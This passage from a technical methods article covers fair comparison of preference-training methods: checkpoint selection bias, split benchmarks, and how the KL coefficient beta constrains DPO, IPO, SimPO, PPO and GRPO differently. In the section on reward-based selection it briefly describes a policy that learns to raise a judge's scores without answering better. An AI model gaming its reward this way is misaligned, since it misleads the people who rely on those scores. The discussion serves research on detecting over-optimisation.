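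Individual results vary considerably around these averages. Choosing the checkpoint by generated accuracy did better than using the last one in 9 of the 19 mathematical configurations and worse in 10. A rule with no average effect can therefore still help the new method and hurt the baseline in a particular comparison.

### Why a selection set buys so little

The model of luck used above for AlpacaEval 2 suggests why the gain is small. With $t$ again for the spread of the checkpoints' true win rates and $v$ for the noise that differs between them, choosing the highest score on a selection set gives an expected true gain over the run's average checkpoint of

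$$m_K\,\frac{t^2}{\sqrt{t^2+v^2}}$$

where $m_K$ is 1.54 for ten checkpoints. Take $t$ = 0.9 pp, a win rate near 30% and errors that correlate at 0.7. The gain is 0.3 pp with 32 selection prompts, 0.7 pp with 300 and 1.0 pp with 805. With perfect knowledge of every checkpoint's quality, it would be 1.4 pp.

These gains are relative to the average checkpoint, but the last checkpoint is usually better than average because most runs improve during training. If it is 0.7 pp better, selecting with 300 prompts does no better on average than taking the last checkpoint. Selection helps when checkpoints differ a lot or when the policy deteriorates late in training, as it may in preference training and reinforcement learning.

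### Reward and preference accuracy

In reinforcement learning, researchers often choose the checkpoint with the highest average reward on held-out prompts. This takes more compute than measuring validation loss, since the policy has to generate answers for the reward model to score. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, uses a careful version of this method for GRPO. The researchers save a checkpoint at every optimiser step and score all of them on a fixed set of held-out questions, which is the same for every run of a given model. They drop any selection question that also appears in the GRPO training data, and the set shares no items with the four benchmarks they report.

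That design keeps the reported benchmarks clean, but it can't detect over-optimisation, because the judge that scores the selection set also supplied the training reward. If the policy has learned to raise that judge's scores without answering better, the rule will favour the checkpoint that does this most. A second reward model trained on different data would reduce the problem but might not remove it, because two reward models can share a bias towards long answers.

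*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) used a PPO checkpoint where average reward was high but its standard deviation had not yet dropped sharply, which the paper treats as a sign that the policy is repeating near-identical answers. For DPO, it used the checkpoint with the largest reward margin between accepted and rejected responses. Both choices address a real risk, but the paper gives no threshold for "high", so another team could pick a different PPO checkpoint from the same curves. Using a different rule for each algorithm may also account for some of any gap between PPO and DPO.

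The reward margin can also mislead, because in DPO it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, $h(y_w)-h(y_l)$. If training lowers $h(y_w)$ to −5 and $h(y_l)$ to −20, the difference is 15, but the preferred response is about 150 times less probable than under the reference model. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tried 16 DPO configurations and found that a positive reward on the chosen response (a log-ratio above zero) was a better guide for choosing checkpoints than either margin or preference accuracy. The researchers reached this conclusion by scoring all 16 on the full tau2-bench, the benchmark on which they report results, so the rule still needs a test on other data.

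### Do results from reinforcement learning contradict this?

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, seem to reach a different conclusion about the last checkpoint. They trained three models of up to about 1 billion parameters with GRPO on three sets of mathematics problems, with three seeds each. Every run had ten checkpoints, and they tested the chosen ones on four benchmarks. When the training set was DeepScaleR, the last checkpoint was best in 2 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the checkpoint with the highest validation reward in none, and the one chosen by their own rule in 9.

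Their rule uses only the training logs and works as follows:

1. For each checkpoint, collect the questions from the 100 training steps before it. The model wrote eight answers to each.
2. Measure the model's uncertainty on each question as the average negative log-probability per token of its answers.
3. Keep the most uncertain few per cent of the questions. The researchers used 3%, 8% or 10% when training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, depending on the model.
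4. Average the training reward on those questions, and choose the checkpoint with the highest average.

The idea is that easy questions no longer distinguish between late checkpoints, while questions the model is unsure about still do. The rule needs no validation set and almost no extra compute.

Counting wins exaggerates how badly the other rules did. If all five rules were equally good, each would come first in only 2.4 of 12 cases on average, ignoring ties. The other rules also did better on the other training sets. When the models were trained on GSM8K, validation reward came first or tied for first in 4 cases and the last checkpoint in 2. On the third set, the last checkpoint came first or tied for first in 3.

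Accuracy averaged over all 36 combinations is 18.7% when keeping the last checkpoint, 18.5% when choosing by validation reward and 19.9% when choosing by the uncertainty rule. Neither study finds a clear gain from choosing a checkpoint on held-out data over keeping the last one.

The evidence that a better rule exists is mixed. For each model and training set, Nguyen and colleagues chose the percentage of questions to keep by accuracy on MATH-500, which is also one of their four reported benchmarks. Their rule beats the last checkpoint by 1.5 percentage points on MATH-500, by 2.8 points on AMC 2023, which they describe as having 50 problems, and by an average of about 0.2 points on the other two benchmarks. The rule may still be useful, but a fair test would fix the percentage in advance or tune it on problems that aren't used in the results.

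### Averaging the weights

Instead of choosing one checkpoint, researchers can average the weights of several from the same run:

$$\bar\theta_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\theta_i$$

Keeping a running average over checkpoints needs no extra training and partly cancels the random fluctuations of single checkpoints, but someone still has to decide where the average ends.

In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) found that the best end point for the average can be much later than the best single checkpoint. They trained image classifiers on data in which about 17% of the labels were wrong. The averaged model's test error was 27.1% when they ended the average at the epoch where the single model had the lowest validation error, and 24.8% when they chose the end point by the averaged model's own validation error. The averaged models also had much smoother curves, which makes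 a lucky peak less likely. The researchers saw a similar reversal when they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on chat data.

Their explanation is that a model's predictions on mislabelled examples change a lot from epoch to epoch, and averaging checkpoints cancels much of what the model memorised from those examples. Preference data also contain many disputed labels, so the same could happen in preference training, but the experiments did not test this. When comparing two methods, researchers should average both methods' checkpoints or neither's, because otherwise they credit the new loss function with a gain that averaging would also have given the baseline.

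### Separate suites and split benchmarks

One way to get a separate selection set is to build two suites of benchmarks, as Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) did for *Tülu 3*, an openly documented recipe for training chat models. They used a development suite to choose data, algorithms and hyperparameters, and did not look at scores on the unseen suite until they had finished. The suites use different tests for the same skills. For math, the development suite has MATH and GSM8K, and the unseen suite has DeepMind Mathematics. For instruction following, the development suite has AlpacaEval 2 and the unseen suite has HREF. The exception is safety, which has no unseen test. This is a serious gap for alignment research, because the design can't show whether gains on the development safety tests carry over to other safety tests.

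AlpacaEval 2 is a development benchmark here, so its scores can contain selection bias. For the largest model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 30.4% after supervised fine-tuning to 49.8% after DPO, and then to 51.4% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Lucky selection is very unlikely to explain the 19.4-point rise, but it could explain the 1.6-point one. The unseen suite is most useful for checking small gains like the second. If a gain doesn't carry over to that suite, the development score may have been lucky, or the two benchmarks may measure different abilities.

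Splitting a single benchmark avoids that ambiguity. Researchers can choose a checkpoint on one half of the prompts and score it on the other, then swap the halves and publish the average of the two held-out scores. Chang and colleagues used the same swap to measure selection bias. At a win rate of 30% on AlpacaEval 2, the standard error is about 2.3 pp on one half of the prompts. The average counts every prompt once, which brings the standard error back to roughly the full benchmark's 1.6 pp.

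Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *CLIPer* to choose a decoding weight, and the same logic applies to checkpoints. Their method steers a model towards a user's preferences with a small classifier, and the weight sets how strongly the classifier acts. They tried six weights on two random subsets of 100 AlpacaEval prompts, comparing the steered model with one that had the preference in its prompt instead.

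| Weight chosen on | Weight | Win rate on the same subset | Win rate on the other subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset 1 | 0.8 | 54.75% | 52.17% |
| Subset 2 | 0.5 | 53.08% | 52.42% |

*Judge: GPT-4o-mini. Averages over six kinds of preference.*

The average win rate drops from 53.9% to 52.3% on the other subset, so about 40% of the apparent lead over a 50% tie disappears. With a reward model as the judge, a weight of 0.8 scored highest on both subsets (tied with 1.0 on one) and won 54.08% on each, so the lead did not shrink. A single split of 200 prompts is noisy, and averaging over many random splits would give a steadier estimate. Su and colleagues used the two subsets only for tuning. They chose 0.8 based on the average of both and ran their main evaluation on prompts from two other datasets.

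Selecting on each half separately may give different models, as it did here. The averaged score then measures the whole procedure of training and selection rather than any one model. A comparison of methods needs that kind of score, but a team that wants to release a model still has to pick one. Splitting the prompts also doesn't correct for any earlier reuse of them while the team was developing its method.

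Nested cross-validation applies the same principle to the training data. Researchers divide the data into, say, five parts and set one aside. They choose hyperparameters by ordinary cross-validation on the other four, then retrain on those four with the best settings and score the model on the part they set aside. They repeat this until each part has been set aside once.

Cawley and Talbot show why the selection has to start over each time. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples and tuned a classifier's hyperparameters on each, step by step, to lower its cross-validated error. On average, the cross-validated error kept falling, but the true error fell for only 30 to 40 steps and then rose. The damage from over-tuning was often about as large as the differences between learning algorithms. They conclude that researchers should compare algorithms together with their selection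 procedures.

The full procedure requires too much compute for most work on language models. With 12 DPO settings and five folds at both levels, it takes 5 × (12 × 5 + 1) = 305 training runs instead of 12. But alignment benchmarks usually have their own prompts, separate from the training data, so a team that only wants to choose among saved checkpoints can split the benchmark prompts without any extra training runs.

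### When methods peak at different steps

Using one rule to choose checkpoints for every method prevents researchers from favouring their own, but the rule may not suit every method equally. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares several ways of preparing training data for agents that carry out tasks over many turns. The researchers scored four checkpoints per method on four benchmarks. Average accuracy peaked at step 600 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning and two other methods, but at step 1,396, the end of the training budget, for two others.

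Three of the methods, including both late ones, had similar validation-loss curves, with a minimum near step 600. Choosing by loss would have kept step 600 for every method, which was right for the early ones but too soon for the late ones. Keeping the last checkpoint would have suited only the late ones. Even step 1,396 may have been too soon for them, because their accuracy was still rising when training ended.

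A fixed stopping point is therefore fair for a claim about a standard recipe, because needing a different stopping point is a real drawback in that setting. To compare methods at their best, researchers also need training runs long enough to include each method's peak.

The number of candidates matters even when the selection set is separate. Extra checkpoints no longer inflate the reported score through luck, but they give a method more chances to include a truly better model. Ordinary training settings can create such differences, as in *StageWell* (2026), a project on Chinese emotional-support dialogues. Its supervised stage kept at most two checkpoints and chose the one with the lowest validation loss. Its DPO stage kept up to ten, had no validation set, and prioritised the checkpoint with the highest evaluation metric if that metric stopped improving while the loss kept falling. If the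 same metric were then used to compare the two stages, DPO would have had both more candidates and a more favourable selection rule.

### A protocol

A comparison of methods at their best can avoid most of these problems with a few steps:

1. Before training, write down the selection rule, the selection set and what happens in a tie. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, for example, breaks ties first by the improvement in preference accuracy over the reference policy and then by the average margin.
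2. Save the same number of checkpoints for each method, at the same fractions of its run: ten checkpoints at 10%, 20% and so on, for instance.
3. Score all of them on the same selection set, with the same judge and decoding settings. The prompts should resemble those of the reported benchmark but overlap with neither it nor the training data.
4. If a method's best checkpoint is its last, repeat the run with a longer schedule, up to a limit that is the same for every method.
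5. Fix the choices, then run the reported benchmark on the chosen checkpoint and the last checkpoint of each method, and publish both scores.

Selecting checkpoints on separate prompts can require fewer judged answers than the biased alternative of selecting them on the reported benchmark. With two methods, ten checkpoints each and 300 selection prompts, the judge scores 6,000 answers for selection. Running AlpacaEval 2 on four checkpoints adds 3,220, for a total of 9,220. Scoring all 20 checkpoints on AlpacaEval 2 would require 16,100. The 300 prompts are only an example, since Chang and colleagues do not establish how many validation examples are enough. Longer runs under step 4 would require more compute.

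Reporting the last checkpoint's score alongside the selected checkpoint's shows how much the result depends on selection. If the new method leads by 2 pp with both selected and last checkpoints, the choice of selection rule matters little. If it leads by 2 pp with selected checkpoints but trails by 1 pp with last ones, its advantage may depend on stopping early, and a user without a good selection set may not get it. If it leads only with last checkpoints, it may deteriorate less than the baseline late in training, which is useful but different from reaching a higher peak.

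## Why the same KL coefficient does not constrain two methods equally

Giving every method the same KL coefficient, β, looks like a controlled experiment. Li varies only the loss and sets β to 0.1 for every preference loss. Sharing one value also prevents a team from searching longer for its own method's best β, and it takes a fifth as many runs as testing five values.

Using the same KL coefficient β for two methods constrains them equally only if β has the same effect in both, but its effect depends on what it multiplies. A fair test of two losses would hold fixed how strongly training keeps the policy near the reference model. Holding β fixed doesn't do that, even in the RLHF objective that β originally comes from.

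### The reward's scale

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

To check the solution stated earlier, write it as

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Expressing the reward through $\pi^*$, as DPO does, cancels the reference model, and the objective becomes

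$$\beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

The reward and β appear in $\pi^*$ only as the ratio $r/\beta$, so multiplying every reward by a constant $c$ has the same effect as dividing β by $c$. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 50% each, and one has the higher reward.

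| Reward gap | β | Probability of the better response | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 73% | 0.11 nats |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 95% | 0.50 nats |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 73% | 0.11 nats |

Tripling the rewards at the same β moves the policy more than four times as far from the reference model. Tripling β as well restores the original policy. A policy that always gives the better response has the largest possible divergence in this example, 0.69 nats.

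Reward scales vary widely in practice. The Bradley–Terry assumption ties a reward model's scale to how often raters agree, whereas a program that checks mathematical answers gives 0 or 1, and some teams rescale their reward model's outputs before training. Two PPO runs with β = 0.1 may therefore constrain their policies very differently. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry scale, so it has the same optimum as PPO at an equal β only if PPO's rewards are on that scale too.

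### DPO and IPO on the same pair

DPO and IPO both train directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward to rescale, yet the same β leads to different policies. In the form that Li uses, the IPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

where $h$ is again the log-ratio of a response. Suppose that many raters compare responses A and B to one prompt, and that a share $p$ of them prefer A. Let $g = h(A) - h(B)$ be the gap in log-ratios. DPO's expected loss on this pair is

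$$-\,p\log\sigma(\beta g) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta g)$$

Its derivative with respect to $g$ is $\beta\,[\sigma(\beta g) - p]$, which is zero when $\sigma(\beta g) = p$. Solving for the gap gives

$$g_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For IPO, the expected loss is

$$p\Big(g-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + (1-p)\Big(g+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The second term has a plus sign because the raters who prefer B reverse the pair. Setting the derivative to zero gives

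$$g_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \frac{2p-1}{2\beta} = \frac{p-0.5}{\beta}$$

At β = 0.1, the optimal gaps are:

| Share of raters who prefer A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 nats | 1.0 nats |
| 80% | 13.9 nats | 3.0 nats |
| 90% | 22.0 nats | 4.0 nats |
| 99% | 46.0 nats | 4.9 nats |
| 100% | no upper limit | 5.0 nats |

With β set to 0.1 for both methods, when 80% of raters prefer A to B, DPO's optimum multiplies the odds of A against B by about a million relative to the reference model, while IPO's multiplies them by 20. To match IPO's optimum, DPO would need a β of 0.46 on this pair and 0.94 on a pair with 99% agreement. No single conversion factor works for a whole dataset, because the right factor depends on how much the raters agree on each pair.

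The last row matters most in practice because many preference datasets have one label per pair, so each pair, taken alone, looks as if everyone preferred the same response. DPO's loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap grows, so the learning rate and the length of the run determine where the gap ends up. IPO's loss rises again once the gap passes 5 nats. The difference is smaller across a whole dataset, because the policy uses the same weights for every pair, and similar pairs with opposite labels push those weights in opposite directions.

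These gaps are the values at the optimum, which a short run may never reach. As Raheja and Pochhi point out, DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimal solution. If a run stops when DPO's gap is 4 nats, its policy may be about as far from the reference model as IPO's, even if the formulas predict a difference after longer training. The gap is also measured on the training pairs, so it is not a KL divergence, which is an average over responses sampled from the policy.

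Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat DPO and IPO as members of one family. Each loss is a convex function $f$ of $\beta g$, and near the reference model it is approximately

$$f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[g] + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[g^2]$$

In the Taylor expansion of the loss $f(\beta g)$ around $g = 0$, minimising the second term widens the gap $g$ in favour of the preferred response, and minimising the third keeps the gap small. The ratio $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$ measures how strongly a loss constrains the policy at a given β. It is 1/2 for DPO's logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss $(\beta g - 1)^2$.

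That form, which Raheja and Pochhi also use, has a target of $1/\beta$, twice the target in Li's version. When 80% of raters prefer the same response in a pair, its optimum at β = 0.1 is 6 nats instead of 3. Two papers can therefore both report IPO at β = 0.1 while their targets differ by a factor of two, and a reader has to check the formula or the code to see which version each used.

Tang and colleagues also tested the prediction on a summarisation task, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. They trained policies with each loss at many values of β for 20,000 steps and scored them every 2,000 steps. The squared loss performed best at a β of about 1, while most of the other losses, including DPO's, performed best at about 10. The direction agrees with the theory, but the factor of ten is rough, because elsewhere they place DPO's best β near 1. The squared loss also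 led to a smaller KL divergence than DPO's loss at large β, though the losses hardly differed at small β.

In a second experiment, with a prompted language model as the judge, every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, so a shared value in that range would have done little harm. The risk of sharing β therefore depends on the task, and researchers can't tell how large it is from runs at one value.

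### What β and γ do in SimPO

In SimPO, β multiplies a different quantity. Let $a(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y|x)$ be the average log-probability per token of a response with $|y|$ tokens. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] - \gamma\Big)$$

SimPO has no reference model, so its β can't penalise distance from one. According to Meng and colleagues, the KL divergence stays low in practice because of small learning rates, varied preference data and the robustness of language models to new training.

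The expression in the outer brackets is zero when the preferred response leads by $\gamma/\beta$ nats per token. Training doesn't stop at this target gap, because the loss keeps falling beyond it, though more slowly. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5, which gives target gaps between 0.2 and 0.75 nats per token.

SimPO's values of β are larger than DPO's mainly because SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, and the average is much smaller in magnitude. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a β of 2 on the average is equivalent to 0.01 on the sum, and a β of 0.1 is equivalent to only 0.0005.

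Setting β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5 in SimPO, as Li did, gives a target gap of 5 nats per token between the average log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Because an average log-probability can't be higher than zero, the tokens of the rejected response would need a typical probability below 0.7% to reach that target, even if the model were certain of every token in the preferred one. With β at 2 and the same γ, the tokens of the preferred response need to be only about 1.3 times as probable as those of the rejected one.

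β also determines which pairs drive the training. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, examine the loss's gradient as a function of the gap per token. Leaving γ aside, its size is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta d)$ at a gap of $d$. Raising β from 5 to 10 roughly doubles the gradient on a pair that the model orders wrongly by 0.5 nats, from 4.6 to 9.9. On a pair that it already orders correctly by 0.5 nats, the gradient falls from 0.38 to 0.07. At β = 0.1, both pairs have a gradient of about 0.05. A high β therefore concentrates training on the model's mistakes, and a β of 0.1 weights all pairs almost equally.

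Fan and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with SimPO and had GPT-4 judge the results. When they trained on pairs with a small reward gap between the two responses, they set β to 2 and lowered γ from 6 to 3 and then to 1. The win rate rose from 3.2% to 46.9% and then 49.5%. When they trained on pairs with a large reward gap, they set β to 10, and the same three values of γ gave 31.5%, 30.7% and 30.2%. They conclude that the effect of γ depends on the data, but the different values of β could explain the contrast equally well, because the target gap $\gamma/\beta$ fell from 3 to 0.5 in the first set of runs and only from 0.6 to 0.1 in the second. Deciding between the two explanations would require runs with the same target gaps on both kinds of data.

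### The penalty in PPO and GRPO

PPO and GRPO both use a reward and a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Their usual implementations differ in how they estimate the KL divergence, where they put the penalty, and how they scale the reward.

Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible responses, so implementations estimate it from the tokens that the policy samples. Let $u_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Two estimators are common:

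$$K1_t = -\log u_t, \qquad K3_t = u_t - 1 - \log u_t$$

K1 and K3 both equal the KL divergence on average, because $u_t$ averages 1 over tokens that the policy samples. K3 usually varies less than K1 and is never negative. PPO for RLHF normally subtracts β times K1 from the reward. GRPO, as described in *expo* (2026), instead adds β times K3 to the loss, with β fixed.

An estimator that gives the right divergence on average can still give the wrong gradient. A change to the policy affects the KL divergence in two ways, by altering the log-ratio of each response and by altering how often the policy writes it. If researchers put the estimate in the loss and differentiate it, they capture only the first effect. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out what remains:

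- With K1 in the loss, the expected gradient is zero, because $\sum_y \pi(y)\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla\sum_y\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$. The term adds noise to training but no pull towards the reference model, so on average any β has the same effect as β = 0.
- With K3 in the loss, the expected gradient is that of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. The best policy is then $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

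This second result treats a whole response as a single choice. An implementation that applies K3 token by token also ignores each token's effect on later tokens.

The two penalties have similar effects while the policy is near the reference model, but their effects differ more as it moves away. In the example with two responses and β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 gives the better response a probability of 71% under the reversed penalty and 73% under the intended one. With a gap of 0.3, the probabilities are 86% and 95%, and the policy moves 0.29 nats from the reference model under the reversed penalty instead of 0.50.

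Tang and Munos found the same pattern in language models. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and a correct gradient gave similar rewards at a similar KL divergence. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with reducing the KL divergence between them as the only objective. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but K3 in the loss made little progress.

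In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested all four combinations of estimator and position. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Estimator and position | Gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | correct on average | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero on average | unstable in several runs |
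| K3 in the reward | biased | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | biased | stable |

With the same β, the choice of estimator and position can determine whether training works at all. The two stable combinations also differed in accuracy. With β at 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by an average relative margin of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and by 16% and 4% for Llama.

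Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the unbiased gradient and recommend it as the default. But their comparison uses a shared β, and in both stable combinations a lower β gave higher accuracy. K3 in the loss may have scored worse because it held the policy closer to the reference model at the same β, as it does in the two-response example. If so, a smaller β would recover some of the accuracy. Tuning β separately for each combination, over a range that extends below 0.05, would test this.

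A much larger mismatch can arise when PPO sums the KL penalty over the whole response and another implementation averages it over tokens. If that implementation subtracts β times the per-token average from the same reward, a β of 0.1 on a 500-token response is equivalent to a β of 0.0002 on the sum. GRPO's objective, as *PEAR* (2025) writes it, averages both the reward term and the penalty over tokens. This preserves the balance between them within a response, but gives each token in a long response less influence than one in a short response.

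After subtracting the group's average from each reward, GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_q$. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that in a large group, this multiplies the ordinary policy gradient by $1/\sigma_q$. If the KL penalty is in the loss, the division doesn't change it, so a coefficient of $\beta$ has the same effect as $\beta\sigma_q$ would with the raw reward. For rewards of 0 or 1, $\sigma_q$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is now the share of correct answers.

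| Correct answers to a prompt | $\sigma_q$ | Equivalent β on the raw reward, for a nominal 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.010 |

On these prompts, a shared β of 0.1 therefore constrains GRPO between two and ten times less than a method that uses the raw reward. The factor differs from prompt to prompt and changes as the policy improves. Tripling every reward also triples $\sigma_q$, so GRPO's update stays the same, but the optimum of PPO with unscaled rewards changes. The same β might then constrain PPO and GRPO equally with one reward model and very unequally with another.

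Dividing rewards by their standard deviation loses more information when groups are small. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses per prompt, this division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. A lead of 0.1 then has the same effect as a lead of 10. The paper also studies a bonus for varied answers, where rescaling shifts the predicted balance between two answers by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Trained 9-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the prediction for groups of four and eight.

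Moving GRPO's penalty into the reward, where PPO puts it, would not make the two methods equivalent. The rescaling would then divide the penalty too, and differences in KL divergence between the responses would add to the standard deviation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that this changes the objective itself, since GRPO with rewards of 0 or 1 maximises a nonlinear function of the success rate. This is consistent with Shah and colleagues' advice to put K1 in the reward, because their main experiments used a simpler algorithm that compares each reward with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

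### When a shared β is legitimate

A shared β is a sound control if the methods use the same loss, reward scale and data. Li, for example, ran DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model in two ways, updating either all the weights or only a small set of added ones (LoRA). Both used the same loss and data, so β had the same meaning in each. Accuracy on school mathematics was 14.4% with full updates and 16.0% with LoRA, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points between seeds.

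A team that compares two preference datasets can easily overlook the requirement of equal data, because it may think β matters only in the loss. Fan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier paper in which researchers trained with DPO on pairs with a small reward gap and on pairs with a large one.

| Training pairs | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reward gap | 43% | 37% | 33% |
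| Large reward gap | 7% | 28% | 31% |
| Difference | 36 pp | 9 pp | 2 pp |

*Win rates.*

At β = 0.1, the small-gap data look far better, but at β = 0.5 the two datasets are nearly tied. When each dataset uses its best β, they differ by 12 percentage points. A paper that reported only one column would mislead readers about which data are better, even though its result would be correct for that β.

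Even if loss, reward scale and data are the same, the factor under study may change how the policy responds to β, so researchers should repeat the comparison at several values of β. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO, using the same recipe and 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. He then used a few short tests to measure the margin by which correct answers were more probable than wrong ones under each model. For Mistral-7B, the average margin on the logic tests was −0.40 at the lowest β, between −0.06 and +0.16 for β from 0.008 to 0.020, and −0.38 at the highest β. The other two models showed no such peak.

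Pollanen describes sharp transitions within the middle range, where the sign of the margin flips between neighbouring values of β. The evidence for these is weak, because the logic score is based on three questions and its standard deviation across five seeds at β = 0.006 was about 0.13, as large as most of the jumps. The drop at both ends of the range is several times larger and harder to attribute to chance. Comparing Mistral with another model only at β = 0.1 would have missed Mistral's better results at lower values.

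Values of β that differ by a factor of about three, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, cover a wide range with few runs. If one method leads at every value and both methods peak inside the range, the shared β is not responsible for the lead. If the order changes, the result holds only for the values tested. If a method is still improving at the edge of the range, the range is too narrow. Methods with different losses or reward scales need separate values of β from the start. Researchers can choose these by tuning each method or by matching the KL divergence measured after training.

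## Comparing methods at the same distance from the reference model

β is a setting whose effect depends on the loss and the reward. The KL divergence of a trained policy is a measurement, and it has the same meaning for every method that starts from the same reference model. Researchers can therefore train each method at several values of β, measure how far each policy moved, and compare scores at equal distances. The plot they need for this is called a score–KL curve.

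### Drawing the curves

1. Train each method at several widely spaced values of β, or of whatever setting controls how far that method moves the policy.
2. Save checkpoints at the same fractions of every run.
3. Have each checkpoint answer a fixed set of held-out prompts, and estimate its KL divergence from those answers.
4. Score every checkpoint on the same prompts with the same judge.
5. Plot score against KL divergence, with all the points of one method together, and fit a smooth curve through them instead of joining up the highest points, which are partly lucky.

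The simplest estimate of the KL divergence is the average log-ratio of a checkpoint's responses. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so averaging over tokens instead gives a number hundreds of times smaller for long answers. The responses must be sampled from the checkpoint. Tang and colleagues show that losses such as DPO's and IPO's keep the policy close to the reference model on the responses in the preference dataset, and that this constraint becomes less closely tied to the KL divergence as the policy moves away from the reference model.

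In this invented example, methods A and B start from the same model, and B's loss restrains the policy more strongly at any given β.

| β | A: KL divergence | A: win rate | B: KL divergence | B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 nats | 24% | 1 nat | 18% |
| 0.1 | 10 nats | 31% | 4 nats | 27% |
| 0.03 | 20 nats | 33% | 10 nats | 34% |
| 0.01 | 40 nats | 28% | 20 nats | 35% |

When A and B are compared at the same distance from the reference model, B leads by 3 pp at 4 nats, 3 pp at 10 nats and 2 pp at 20 nats. B's best score is also higher than A's. A paper that gave both methods a β of 0.1 would instead report that A wins by 4 pp, because at that β A has moved 10 nats from the reference model and B only 4.

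In practice, methods are rarely measured at exactly the same distances, so researchers have to interpolate between points. They shouldn't extrapolate beyond them. A's win rate decreases between 20 and 40 nats, but B has no point beyond 20, so the table doesn't show whether B's win rate would decrease too.

### The first reward–KL plot for DPO

The original DPO paper contains an early comparison of this kind. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They varied β for DPO (0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5) and the target KL divergence for PPO (3, 6, 9 and 12 nats). In a total of 22 runs across all methods, they measured the average reward and the KL divergence every 100 steps until training converged.

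DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence, even when PPO was trained directly on the true reward. Since the two methods share an objective, the gap suggests that DPO optimised it better in this experiment. Rafailov and colleagues looked at both reward and KL divergence because a slightly higher reward at a much higher KL divergence isn't necessarily desirable.

Rafailov and colleagues could draw this plot because they knew the true reward. They didn't have one for summarisation, so they compared win rates across sampling temperatures. At their best temperatures, DPO won about 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 57%. These win rates don't measure how far either policy had moved from the reference model, and the researchers say they barely tuned DPO's β on this task. The evidence that DPO is more efficient per nat therefore comes from one small, artificial task.

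### Over-optimisation

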